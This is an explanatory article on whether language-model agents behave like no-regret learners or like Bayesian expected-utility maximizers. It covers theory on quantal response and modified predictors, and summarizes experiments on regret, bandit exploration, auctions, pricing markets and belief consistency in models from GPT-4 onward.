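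The result changes if the agent adds a little noise. In a quantal response, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(expected payoff/τ), where τ sets the amount of noise. Mohri and colleagues set τ to 1/√T for a game of T rounds and pair this response with a simple predictor, the Polya urn. The urn starts with a count of one for each state, adds one to a state's count each time that state occurs, and forecasts in proportion to the counts. For two states this is Laplace's rule of succession, so the predictor is Bayesian.

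Quantal responses to this predictor have average regret of order (ln T + ln N)/√T on every sequence, where N is the number of actions. An action's expected payoff under the forecast is nearly its average payoff over past rounds, and putting that average into the exponential gives Hedge's weights with a learning rate that falls over time. For an agent that guesses bits for 10,000 rounds, the standard analysis bounds total regret at about 180 points, compared with 59 for Hedge with the best fixed learning rate.

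This agent looks very much like an expected-utility maximizer. In the 10,000-round game, where τ is 0.01, it guesses 1 with a probability above 99.9999% after 60 ones and 40 zeros. It randomizes noticeably only when the forecast is close to even. For example, after 51 ones and 49 zeros, it guesses 1 about 88% of the time. Mohri and colleagues show that the noise lowers expected payoff by at most τ ln N per round, or 0.007 points here. They also note that a quantal response maximizes expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. One could therefore describe the agent as a Bayesian with a slight preference for unpredictability.

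Their main theorem covers predictors that don't have this property. It takes any predictor and adds a check:

1. In each round, compare the average payoff from quantal responses to the original predictor with the average payoff from quantal responses to the Polya urn.
2. As long as the original hasn't fallen too far behind, use its forecasts unchanged.
3. If it ever does, use the Polya urn for the rest of the game.

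The allowed shortfall after s rounds is (ln N)/√T + √(8(1 + α)(ln T)/s), where the designer chooses α. Suppose α is 1, the game lasts 10,000 rounds, and a predictor always gives 1 a probability of two thirds. If every outcome is 0, the switch happens after about 150 rounds. The modified predictor has low regret on every sequence.

If the states really come from the original predictor's distribution, the probability of the switch is at most N·T^(−α), which is 0.0002 in this example. The same bound applies to the total variation distance between the predictors, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Mohri and colleagues call the predictors exponentially close, although this bound shrinks only as a power of the number of rounds. On 10,000 states from the original distribution, there is at least a 99.98% chance that both agents act with identical probabilities in every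 round. The agents are therefore nearly indistinguishable on such states, even though one has a guarantee against every opponent and the other may have none.

### Predictors with limited memory

The theorem assumes that the predictor has access to the whole history. A predictor with a context window has access to only the last L states, and some of these predictors are far from every low-regret predictor with the same window. The proof uses a de Bruijn sequence, a cycle of bits in which every string of L bits appears exactly once. For L = 3, one such cycle is 00010111. One source of bits always follows the cycle, producing 1 after 000 and 0 after 001. Another always produces the opposite bit.

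If the first L bits are random, both sources produce every string of L bits equally often, so a predictor that sees only L bits can't tell which source produced them. If it stays close to the first source, it is nearly always wrong about the second. Any predictor whose window is half as long as the game must either differ from the first source by more than 1/24 in total variation distance or have an average regret above 1/24 on some sequence. Over 10,000 rounds, that regret adds up to more than 416 points.

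More memory solves this problem. If the modified predictor has access to Δ more states than the original, its average regret falls roughly as 1/√Δ while its forecasts stay close to the original's.

Mohri and colleagues also show that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, needs only four more layers to approximate the modified predictor. They then trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits. In the original data, each bit had a one-third chance of being 1 in the first half of the sequence and a two-thirds chance in the second. For the modified version, they added Polya-urn sequences on which the original transformer had high regret, and trained only on the part after its regret became high. The modified transformer had vanishing regret on all eight test distributions. On the original distribution, it matched the original transformer's regret of about −0.16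 per round. This regret is negative because changing the guess halfway through beats any fixed guess.

| Compared with the original transformer | Distance over whole sequences | Average distance per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, different random seed | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| Modified for low regret | 0.76 | 0.020 |
| Trained only on the Polya urn | 1.00 | 0.153 |

Training did not reproduce the tiny distance in the theorem. But the modified transformer's individual forecasts were only slightly further from the original's than those of a second transformer trained on the same data. An observer who didn't know how much ordinary training runs vary would have trouble detecting the modification.

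Good performance on ordinary data is weak evidence for either model, because an expected-utility maximizer with accurate beliefs has low regret, and a no-regret agent can act almost exactly like an expected-utility maximizer. Wald's theorem makes the two even harder to tell apart. It implies that for any undominated strategy, we can find a prior after the fact under which that strategy maximizes expected utility.

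### Tests on which the models differ

The two models are easier to tell apart if we fix the agent's prior before the test and require exact best responses. The table compares such an agent with Hedge and other no-regret rules.

| Situation | Exact best response to a fixed prior | No-regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent can predict the agent's guesses | Loses every round | Has regret within its bound |
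| Two actions are almost equally good | Always takes the better one | Often takes both |
| Someone offers information for a price | Pays up to its expected value | Has no set price at first, but can learn whether paying is worthwhile |
| Independent draws appear in a different order | Makes the same choice | Hedge with a fixed learning rate makes the same choice, but other rules may not |
| Payoffs change but the evidence doesn't | Changes its choice at once if another action is now better | May keep its old choice for a while |

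The two models' scores differ most against a predictable opponent. High regret against such an opponent, which GPT-4 showed in Park and colleagues' tests, is evidence against the regret model. Low regret is evidence against exact best responses, but it is consistent with an agent that responds to its beliefs with some noise.

Randomization alone is ambiguous. In guessing games, quantal response is the same as sampling from a next-token predictor at temperature τ, which engineers normally set for reasons unrelated to regret. Randomization that depends on the length of the game is better evidence of regret minimization. If one of two actions is 10 points ahead, Hedge with its usual learning rate chooses it 91% of the time in a 100-round game and 56% of the time in a 10,000-round game. An expected-utility maximizer whose choices don't affect future rounds has no reason to choose differently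 based on how many remain. However, versions of Hedge that adjust their learning rate during play don't require the game's length as an input either.

One useful test is how much an agent will pay for information. A Bayesian can give a coin a 50% chance of heads either because it doesn't know the coin's bias or because it has strong evidence that the coin is close to fair. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call uncertainty epistemic if more data can reduce it and aleatoric if more data can't. Suppose an agent wins a prize for guessing a new coin's next toss and thinks every bias is equally likely. Seeing one toss first raises its chance of being right from 1/2 to 2/3, so it should pay up to a sixth of the prize to see it. If it has already seen 500 heads and 500 tails, another toss is worth only about 0.0005 of the prize. Hedge's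 weights on heads and tails are equal in both cases, so they give no reason to pay more for a toss of the new coin.

The order test applies to exchangeable data, in which every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. Under Laplace's rule, the sequences 110 and 011 each have a probability of 1/12, and the next forecast is the same after both. By de Finetti's theorem, under mild conditions, an infinite sequence of forecasts does not depend on order in this way exactly when it comes from Bayesian updating on independent draws from an unknown distribution.

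Falck and colleagues test language models for a related property, the martingale property. Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the next result directly, or first invent results for some of the missing patients and then predict. Averaged over the invented results, the two predictions should agree, since the model has received no new information. Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in some language models. These violations count against Bayesian updating only if the model believes that order is irrelevant, because a Bayesian who suspects a trend is right to pay attention to order. They also don't support Hedge, because Hedge with a fixed learning rate ignores the order of past payoffs too.

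Changing the payoffs tests whether an agent keeps its beliefs separate from its goals. Suppose the walker has seen 60 rainy and 40 dry days, and a dry stroll without an umbrella then rises in value from 3 to 10 points. An expected-utility maximizer who puts the chance of rain at about 60% leaves the umbrella at home immediately. If Hedge has stored only past payoffs, it starts with the umbrella 80 points ahead. Going without it now earns 2 more points per day on average, so the weights take about 40 days to become equal. But if Hedge has a record of the weather, it can recalculate the past payoffs and switch on the first day.

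*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that learn which part of their environment someone has altered and then choose a policy. If such an agent has low regret after every local alteration, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility, and the model's error goes to zero as the regret does. Low regret in a single environment doesn't require this much knowledge, so observing an agent in varied environments reveals more than observing it for longer in one.

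### Inferring payoffs from low regret

These tests assume that we know the agent's payoffs. In many markets we don't, and economists have traditionally inferred them by assuming equilibrium. If every bidder in an auction best-responds to the others, an analyst can usually infer from each bid a single value that the bidder places on the item.

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replace this with the assumption that bidders have low regret. They study auctions for advertisements beside search results, in which an advertiser pays only when someone clicks. The analyst sees the bids and the auction rules but not what a click is worth to the advertiser. For each fixed bid that the advertiser could have used throughout, the analyst calculates how many more clicks it would have brought (ΔP) and how much more it would have cost (ΔC). If the value of a click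 is v and the advertiser's regret is at most ε, then for every such bid

v · ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

Suppose an advertiser's varying bids brought 10 clicks per 100 searches at a cost of $8. A constant high bid would have brought 14 clicks for $16, and a constant low bid 7 clicks for $5. If the advertiser has no regret relative to the high bid, the four extra clicks are worth at most the extra $8 they would have cost, so a click is worth at most $2. If it has no regret relative to the low bid, the three clicks it would have lost are worth at least the $3 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least $1. If we allow a regret of up to $1 per 100 searches, the range widens to $0.67 to $2.25.

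The data therefore give a set of possible pairs of value and regret. More alternative bids usually make the set smaller, and the set can exclude zero regret. If the high bid had cost only $12 and the low bid only $3.50, no value of a click would bring the advertiser's regret below about $0.86. Regret would be lowest at a value of about $1.21. Analysts who want a single estimate often choose the value with the lowest regret.

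Nekipelov and colleagues applied a version of this method to nine advertising accounts on Bing over one week. All nine came from the same industry and changed their bids often, which suggests that they used algorithms. For each advertisement, the researchers chose the value per click that gave the smallest regret relative to the payoff of the best fixed bid. By these estimates, advertisers typically bid about 60% of what a click was worth to them. Almost 30% of the advertisements in an account had relative regret close to zero or negative. The rest were spread fairly evenly up to about 40%, so some earned only about 60% of what the best fixed bid would have.

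Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the higher figures as a sign that the algorithms were still learning. They also say that about half of the advertisements had reached a stable state, which is hard to reconcile with the 30% whose regret was near zero. Poor algorithms could equally explain the regret, and so could values that changed during the week, because the method assumes a fixed value. Nobody knew the true values, so the study couldn't check its estimates.

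Laboratory experiments can tell the two models apart because the experimenters choose the bidders' values. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied the method to human bidders by calculating the regret for each of 60 possible values and selecting the value with the least regret. Hartline reports that a later version by Nisan and Noti predicted the behavior of human subjects better than classical models did. In online auctions, a related method by Noti and Syrgkanis also predicted bidders' behavior better than classical econometrics did when conditions changed, such as the supply of advertising space. These results give the regret model some support for predicting behavior in new conditions, but only in markets where an analyst can calculate what other bids would have earned.

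*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly models AI learners under two alternative assumptions, that the learner has no regret or that it makes quantal responses to estimates it updates over time. The choice matters because the no-regret assumption constrains only the learner's total payoff, while the quantal assumption also specifies how it chooses in each round.

### An experiment that would separate them

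The following experiment uses known payoffs and combines two of the tests. It would suit an AI system that researchers can copy and reset, as long as the whole game fits in the system's context window.

1. Researchers tell the system that it will guess bits and earn a point for each correct guess. In each round, it states a probability for guessing 1, and a random number generator draws the guess. This prevents the system's sampling temperature from deciding the result.
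2. For 1,000 rounds, each bit is 1 with a probability of 0.6, whatever the system guesses. Always guessing 1 earns about 600 points. Hedge stays within about 19 points of the best fixed guess, while a system that ignores the evidence and guesses at random falls about 100 points behind.
3. The researchers save a copy and announce that a correct guess of 0 will now earn 3 points. Guessing 0 is now worth 1.2 points per round and guessing 1 is worth 0.6. A system with separate beliefs should switch at once. A version of Hedge that stored only its old payoffs would need about 330 more rounds to favor 0, because 1 starts about 200 points ahead.
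4. A fresh copy plays 1,000 rounds for one point per correct guess against an opponent that sees its stated probability before each draw. The opponent always picks the less likely bit, or tosses a coin if the two are equally likely. An exact best responder earns nothing unless it is indifferent, while the best fixed guess earns at least 500 points. Hedge again stays within about 19 points of the best fixed guess.

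The random guesser would do well in step 4, so the biased coin in step 2 is needed to exclude it. If a system passes step 2, the other two results can combine in four ways.

| After the payoffs change | Against the opponent | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches at once | High regret | Fits exact best responses to beliefs |
| Switches slowly | Low regret | Fits Hedge with stored payoffs |
| Switches at once | Low regret | Fits noisy responses to beliefs, or Hedge with a record of past bits |
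| Switches slowly | High regret | Fits neither model well |

Researchers should repeat the experiment with other payoffs and opponents, because low regret on a few sequences doesn't establish a bound for all of them. They could also give a fresh copy of the system the bits from step 2 in a different order to test whether it treats them as independent.

Even with many repetitions, the experiment couldn't identify the process inside the system. A system that switches at once and has low regret might count past bits, form a forecast and make a quantal response, or it might calculate what each guess would have earned and apply exponential weights. With matching starting weights and learning rates, the two procedures give the same probabilities in every round. The algorithm that adds random bonuses to past payoffs is a third possibility, since Hartline notes that bonuses from a particular distribution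 reproduce exponential weights. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) suggests that the shape of the set of possible values and regrets could help identify a bidder's learning algorithm. That could work for algorithms that choose differently, but not for these three.

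## How much regret language-model agents have in repeated decisions and games

Park and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure regret in language models, testing GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. These models all date from 2024 or earlier and are now several generations old.

In each round, the researchers put the full history of losses for every action into the prompt, including actions the model hadn't favored. The model then output a probability for each action. The researchers instructed it to use the history but didn't say how, and they didn't mention regret in the prompt.

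### Results over 25 rounds

Most runs lasted 25 rounds, with two actions and losses between 0 and 10. The researchers generated four kinds of losses:

- Uniform: each action's losses are independent draws from a range chosen at random.
- Gaussian: each action's losses vary around a random average, following a bell curve.
- Linear trend: each action's loss moves steadily from one random value to another.
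- Sine trend: each action's loss rises and falls in a regular wave.

For comparison, they ran tuned versions of two no-regret algorithms, a form of Hedge and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random bonuses to past payoffs.

They used two statistical checks for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The first counts how often the average regret falls from one round to the next. If falls were no more likely than rises, and each step were independent, at least 17 falls in 24 steps would occur about 3% of the time. The second fits a curve in which regret after t rounds is proportional to tᵝ. A β below 1 indicates that average regret is falling, and Hedge's guarantee corresponds to a β of 0.5.

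| Losses | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Linear trend | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Sine trend | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

GPT-4 passed both checks on all four kinds and sometimes had lower regret than the two algorithms. Mixtral's exponents were also below 1, but it passed the first check at the usual 5% level only on the Gaussian losses.

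GPT-4 did especially well when Park and colleagues varied the losses over time and compared it with the best action in each round instead of the best fixed action. When the losses drifted gradually, GPT-4 fell short of that benchmark by an average of 12.6 points over 25 rounds, while versions of the two algorithms that restart periodically to forget old data fell short by 35 to 37. When the losses flipped abruptly three times, GPT-4's shortfall rose to 30 points, compared with 36 for the algorithms.

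Copies of a model also played games against each other. They never saw the payoff table, but after each round, each copy learned what each of its actions would have earned against the strategies the others had just used. The games included six standard two-player types, with 20 runs of each, and 50 three-player and 50 four-player games with random payoffs between 0 and 10. GPT-4's exponent was 0.63 with two players, 0.69 with three and 0.80 with four, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed between 0.90 and 0.93.

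Low regret isn't always good for the players. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each cooperation adds 1 point of regret, so two players with no regret both defect every round and earn 2 points each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

### What an exponent below 1 shows

In longer tests, the researchers replaced GPT-4 with the cheaper GPT-4o. For the 500-round tests, they also shortened the prompt by giving each action's total past loss instead of the full history. The table shows the fitted exponents.

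| Losses | GPT-4o | Hedge | Follow-the-perturbed-leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine trend | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All of GPT-4o's exponents are below 1, but on the uniform losses its exponent was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for Hedge. If these rates continued, GPT-4o would need about 100 times as many rounds to halve its average regret, while Hedge would need about 6 times as many. The shorter prompt may partly explain GPT-4o's higher exponent. In 100-round runs with the full history, its exponents were 0.47 on uniform losses and 0.56 on Gaussian ones.

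A fitted exponent describes only the observed rounds, and regret can behave differently later. Suppose an agent loses 5 extra points at the start and another half point every round. Its regret grows linearly, so it is not a no-regret agent. But over 25 rounds its average regret falls every round and the fitted exponent is about 0.40, so it passes both checks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their first check is weaker than a test of whether average regret approaches zero.

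The p-values reported with the exponents don't help much either. An exponent of 1.96 also gets a p-value of 0.0, so the tests seem to check whether the exponent differs from zero, not whether it is below 1.

The choice of losses also limits what the results show. When losses are drawn independently, an agent that always takes the best action so far usually has low regret. GPT-4's success on the uniform and Gaussian losses is therefore as consistent with responding exactly optimally to past averages as with using a no-regret algorithm. Harder sequences are better evidence because the two methods can have different regret on them.

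### Two sequences on which GPT-4 failed

The researchers began with a textbook sequence of losses designed to defeat "follow the leader", the strategy of always choosing the action with the lowest total loss so far. In the first round, the first action loses 5 points and the second loses none. After that, the two actions take turns losing 10 points, starting with the second. From the second round on, an agent that follows the leader loses 10 points every round, while an agent that always chooses the same action loses about half as much overall.

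GPT-4 predicted the alternation and had low regret. It had negative regret on a 500-round sequence that alternates for the first 100 or 200 rounds and then gives the first action a loss of 10 every round. That result was with the full history, and it means GPT-4 lost less than it would have by always choosing either action. When it saw only the totals, which hide the order of past losses, it had much higher regret than the standard algorithms.

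Park and colleagues then made the alternation harder to predict. In each of 25 rounds, one action loses the agent between 9 and 10 points. The other loses it 25 points divided by the round number, capped at 10, so this loss falls from 10 to 1 over the run. The actions swap roles every round. The fitted exponent for regret growth was 1.96 for GPT-4 and 2.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Regret could grow that fast here because the gap between the good and the bad action widens during the run, but it can't keep doing so, because no agent can lose more than 10 points per round.

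The second failure involved an adaptive opponent. After GPT-4 stated its probabilities, the researchers assigned a loss of 10 points to whichever action it favored and no loss to the other. An agent that favors an action with probability p loses 10p points per round on average, while the better fixed action loses at most 5. If p is 80%, the agent's regret is therefore at least 3 points per round. To have low regret, an agent must keep its probabilities close to one half and keep changing which action it favors. GPT-4's exponent was 1.13 and GPT-4 Turbo's was 1.08.

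These short runs are also hard for algorithms with a proven guarantee. Hedge's exponent was 0.98 on the noisy alternation and 0.51 against the adaptive opponent, and it failed the first check both times. But GPT-4 did clearly worse, and the opponent that defeated it followed a one-line rule. This is strong evidence that GPT-4, as prompted in these tests, was not a no-regret agent. The researchers decline to say whether language models are no-regret learners, citing the mixed results and how quickly models change.

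### Why a text predictor might have low regret

GPT-4 had low regret on the easier sequences even though it was trained to predict text. When the models described how they chose, they tended to describe adding up or averaging past losses and then randomizing, as no-regret algorithms do. Park and colleagues suggest that models could learn to choose this way from records of human choices.

They give the example of a text that reports how often someone clicked on three movies (three times on A, eight on B and five on C). A survey answer then names the person's favorite. The answer depends on the person's tastes, and the clicks are only noisy evidence of those tastes. To predict such answers well, a model must estimate the probability that each movie is the favorite, given the clicks.

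In the mathematical version, each action has a hidden true loss. The training text contains noisy observations of these losses, followed by the action that is truly best. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the prior over the true losses is nearly flat. After t observations, the ideal predictor gives each action the probability that it has the lowest value of

total observed loss + σ√t · z

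where z is a separate draw from a standard normal distribution for each action. If the totals after 100 rounds are 500 and 520 and σ is 2, the first action gets a probability of about 76%.

This rule is follow-the-perturbed-leader, with random terms that grow at about the right rate to keep regret low on any bounded sequence. The guarantee also covers adversarial environments, even though the training data come from stable ones. The rule is also a form of posterior sampling, so a Bayesian predictor can produce a no-regret agent without any training on regret.

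The theorem assumes that the true losses and the noise follow normal distributions, that the text names the best action, and that training finds the ideal predictor. The researchers relax some of these conditions, but they call the explanation highly hypothetical because only the companies know how these models were trained.

Park and colleagues tested the rule by fitting its noise level to some of GPT-4's choices and using it to predict GPT-4's regret on other runs. On the four original kinds of losses, the fitted rule's exponent was 0.51, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4. This is only limited evidence that GPT-4 follows the rule, since two agents can have the same regret and make different choices. The rule did not predict GPT-4's behavior on the two failure sequences. They conclude that GPT-4 can imitate the rule but doesn't always do so. If the theorem's assumptions held for GPT-4, it would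 have had low regret on those sequences in the long run, so at least one assumption is probably false.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) explains good play in repeated games in terms of expected utility rather than regret. Its agents update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and learn to respond almost optimally to them.

### When the model sees only the payoff of its own action

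In a bandit problem, an agent learns only the reward from the action it chose. It must sometimes try actions that look worse, because otherwise it can't find out whether it was wrong about them.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on multi-armed bandit problems. In the main one, the model repeatedly chooses among five buttons. One gives a point with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. With a basic prompt, in more than 60% of its 500-round runs, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button for the rest of the run. Each round without that button adds 0.2 points of regret on average, so regret grows linearly from then on.

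The same thing happens to a simple greedy rule that tries each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average. If the best button gives no points on its first trial and another button gives one, the best button's average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the rule never tries the best button again. In this problem, that happens about 35% of the time.

The researchers varied the prompt in several ways, such as describing the buttons as advertisements or asking the model to reason step by step. With some prompts, the model chose all buttons about equally often, which also gives linear regret. The only combination that led to good exploration was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, listed the number of trials and the average payoff for each button, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 then earned about as much as Thompson sampling,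 a standard bandit algorithm. The main tests used only 10 or 20 runs per prompt because each run requires at least 100 calls to the model.

Summaries helped here but hurt GPT-4 on the long alternating sequence. Counts and averages contain everything an agent needs when payoffs are independent draws, but they omit any pattern in the order of the payoffs.

In their own bandit tests, Park and colleagues adjusted the losses they reported to the model to account for the payoffs it didn't see. If the model took an action with probability 25% and lost 2 points, the prompt reported a loss of 8 for that action and 0 for the others. These estimates are correct on average, and Exp3 uses the same correction. Without the correction, in 20% of runs on the five-button problem, GPT-4o never chose the best button in the second half of the game. With the correction, this happened in no runs. This shows that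 GPT-4o can use good estimates when researchers supply them.

Later studies found similar weaknesses. According to *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4 often settled on a poor option early unless prompted to explore. Even then, it had trouble when the options' success rates differed by only 0.2. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) gave models a record of past choices and asked for the best action in a new situation. Reasoning models did better than others, but performance fell as the tasks grew from small to moderate size.

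The names of the options can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested three newer models on problems in which the names suggested either the best option or a bad one. With three options, Qwen3-32B's normalized regret after nine turns was 0.00 with helpful names and 0.79 with misleading ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all the options, and its regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27, but it reached 0.60 with five options and misleading names. The names seem to work like a strong prior, and nine turns are too few to test whether the models would recover from a misleading one.

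At least one recent model still explores poorly. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), models take a limited number of noisy measurements and then pick an option. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, lost 0.93 points through poor exploration and 0.16 through poor final selection. It ran at its lowest reasoning setting and wasn't told that measurements could be wrong.

### Newer models in auctions and markets

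I found no test of external regret on a current frontier model. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) still describes regret minimization as an unsolved problem for language models and studies how to train for it directly. But the evidence it cites comes from papers published in 2024 and 2025.

Recent tests use "regret" to mean other things. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's decisions with the best decisions under the correct posterior. On one task, GPT-5.5's normalized regret was 0.029 without reasoning and 0.005 with a medium amount. This measures how closely GPT-5.5 matches an expected-utility maximizer with accurate beliefs, but doesn't test how it performs on arbitrary sequences.

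Repeated auctions are a good setting to look for learning because bidders face the same decision many times. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), GPT-4o bid in 15 rounds of sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. Its average deviation from the optimal bid was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five, so it showed no sign of learning. It also didn't improve in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

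*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models in a simulated market called Bazaar. Each model offers products to 24 customers for about 80 rounds, competing against three simple programs that adjust their prices. It has to infer each customer's preferences from which offers win. Partway through, half of the customers change their preferences without warning.

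The study calculates regret against an oracle that knows each customer's preferences and the rival offers, and always picks the most profitable product and price. This is a much harder standard than the best fixed action, so a model could fall far short of the oracle and still have low external regret.

| Agent | Average profit | Share of the oracle's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | 32% |
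| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 23% |
| Thompson sampling | $1,426 | not reported |
| EXP4 | $1,023 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking off | $1,001 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | $266 | 3% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 about seven times as profitable. It lost far fewer of the sales it could have won at a profit, but gave up more money by charging too little on the sales it made.

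The best models earned about twice as much as Thompson sampling and nearly three times as much as EXP4, a no-regret algorithm related to Exp3. This doesn't show that the models have better regret guarantees. The algorithms learned only whether each offer won, while the models also saw the winning product and its price. The market is also too short for a worst-case guarantee to matter. With 125 possible products and at most 1 point per round, Exp3's regret bound for one customer over 80 rounds is about 311 points, but regret can't exceed 80 points under any algorithm.

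Some models that learned quickly at first adapted badly later. After the preferences changed, the win rates of GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the affected sales ended about 19 percentage points below their earlier peaks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's ended slightly above its peak. Ahmed and colleagues found from the models' notes that the models detected the losses within a few rounds. Those that failed to recover then settled on one new hypothesis and kept adjusting its details.

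Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, put language models into markets where two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Against learners such as Exp3, the models earned higher profits by adapting faster. In markets without language models, learners that see only their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. The models' advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that calculate what every price would have earned.

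Language models competing with each other could keep prices high when they chose a price every period and saw a full record of both sellers' prices. They moved toward the competitive price when they instead chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods and saw only summaries of their own profits.

Bichler and colleagues don't report the language models' regret, but it would be large if prices stayed high. Suppose production costs nothing, and two sellers each charge $10 and split 100 customers equally, earning $500 each per period. If one seller had charged $9 while its rival kept charging $10, it would have won all 100 customers and earned $900, so each seller's external regret is at least $400 per period. But the rival would probably have cut its price too, leaving both sellers with less than $500.

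## Whether language models' choices fit beliefs and a utility function

If the expected-utility model fits language models, their choices should follow from a stable utility function and probabilities updated by Bayes's rule. Researchers have mostly tested these requirements separately, and language models meet some much better than others.

### The martingale test

Falck and colleagues tested forecasts alone, without asking the models to choose anything. Their martingale property requires that, given the same data, a model's forecast for the next outcome equal its forecast for any later one:

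P(outcome n + 1 is z | first n outcomes) = P(outcome n + k is z | first n outcomes)

A learner that follows Laplace's rule and has seen two 1s and a 0 gives a probability of 3/5 that the next outcome will be a 1. That forecast would rise to 4/6 after another 1 and fall to 3/6 after a 0. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities, these average 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, so its forecast for the outcome after next is also 3/5. A second learner gives 70% to whichever outcome it has seen more often, and 50% to each if they are tied. After the same three outcomes, it gives a 70% chance that the next outcome will be a 1, but only a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64% chance that the one after that will be.

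A Bayesian's two forecasts can't differ like this on exchangeable data, where order carries no information. The rules of probability require the forecast for a distant outcome to equal the average of the forecasts the learner would make after seeing the outcomes in between. Exchangeability also makes the next outcome and the distant one equally probable. Together, these requirements give the martingale property.

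Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, a model saw 50 tosses of a coin and then repeatedly generated 25 or 100 more. With 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian learner. The main exception was GPT-4, which fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 generated tosses, models fell outside the range more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on a plain-language task about patients with a symptom and a disease.

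The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than they look. If a model follows Bayes's rule at 99% of steps, it has a 22% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The researchers recognized this problem, so they kept the sequences fairly short and removed outliers.

They also measured how much the coin's implied bias varied across a model's generated sequences. For a Bayesian, four times as much data should roughly halve this spread. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

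All these models date from 2024 or earlier. A model could also pass the test without using its forecasts to make choices.

### Whether stated probabilities explain choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested the link between forecasts and actions. They asked when a model's choices could come from an agent that really believes the probabilities the model states. They didn't assume any particular utility function, and they didn't require exact best responses. Their agent picks the probabilities λ of its actions to maximize

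Σₐ λₐ · (expected utility of action a) − C(λ)

where C is a cost that depends on how the agent spreads its choices. Ordinary expected-utility maximization (with C at zero) and quantal response are both special cases. The utility of an action may depend on whether the patient is ill, for example, but not on other details of the case. Without this limit, some utility function would fit any behavior.

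The choices must meet two conditions. First, the model's stated probability must contain all the information about the outcome that the model used in choosing. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, 18 of whom are ill. The rate of illness is then 45% among the patients it diagnosed and 20% among the rest, so its choices used information that its stated probabilities left out.

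The second condition is that choices respond correctly to the stated probability. With two possible states, this means that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model must move toward actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. The researchers searched for any utility function under which the choices fit this pattern. They prove that the two conditions are necessary, and also sufficient if the cost C is allowed to have flat stretches.

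The tests covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For 200 cases per task, each model gave a probability and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models were GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted who was ill from the model's stated probability alone, then from that probability and the model's action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 at high effort and for DeepSeek, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal effort, and 15% for Llama. In half of the combinations, the improvement was not clearly above zero.

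The second condition held more often. Choices rose strictly with stated probability in 9 combinations, and in 6 more the data were consistent with choices that never fell as stated probability rose. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

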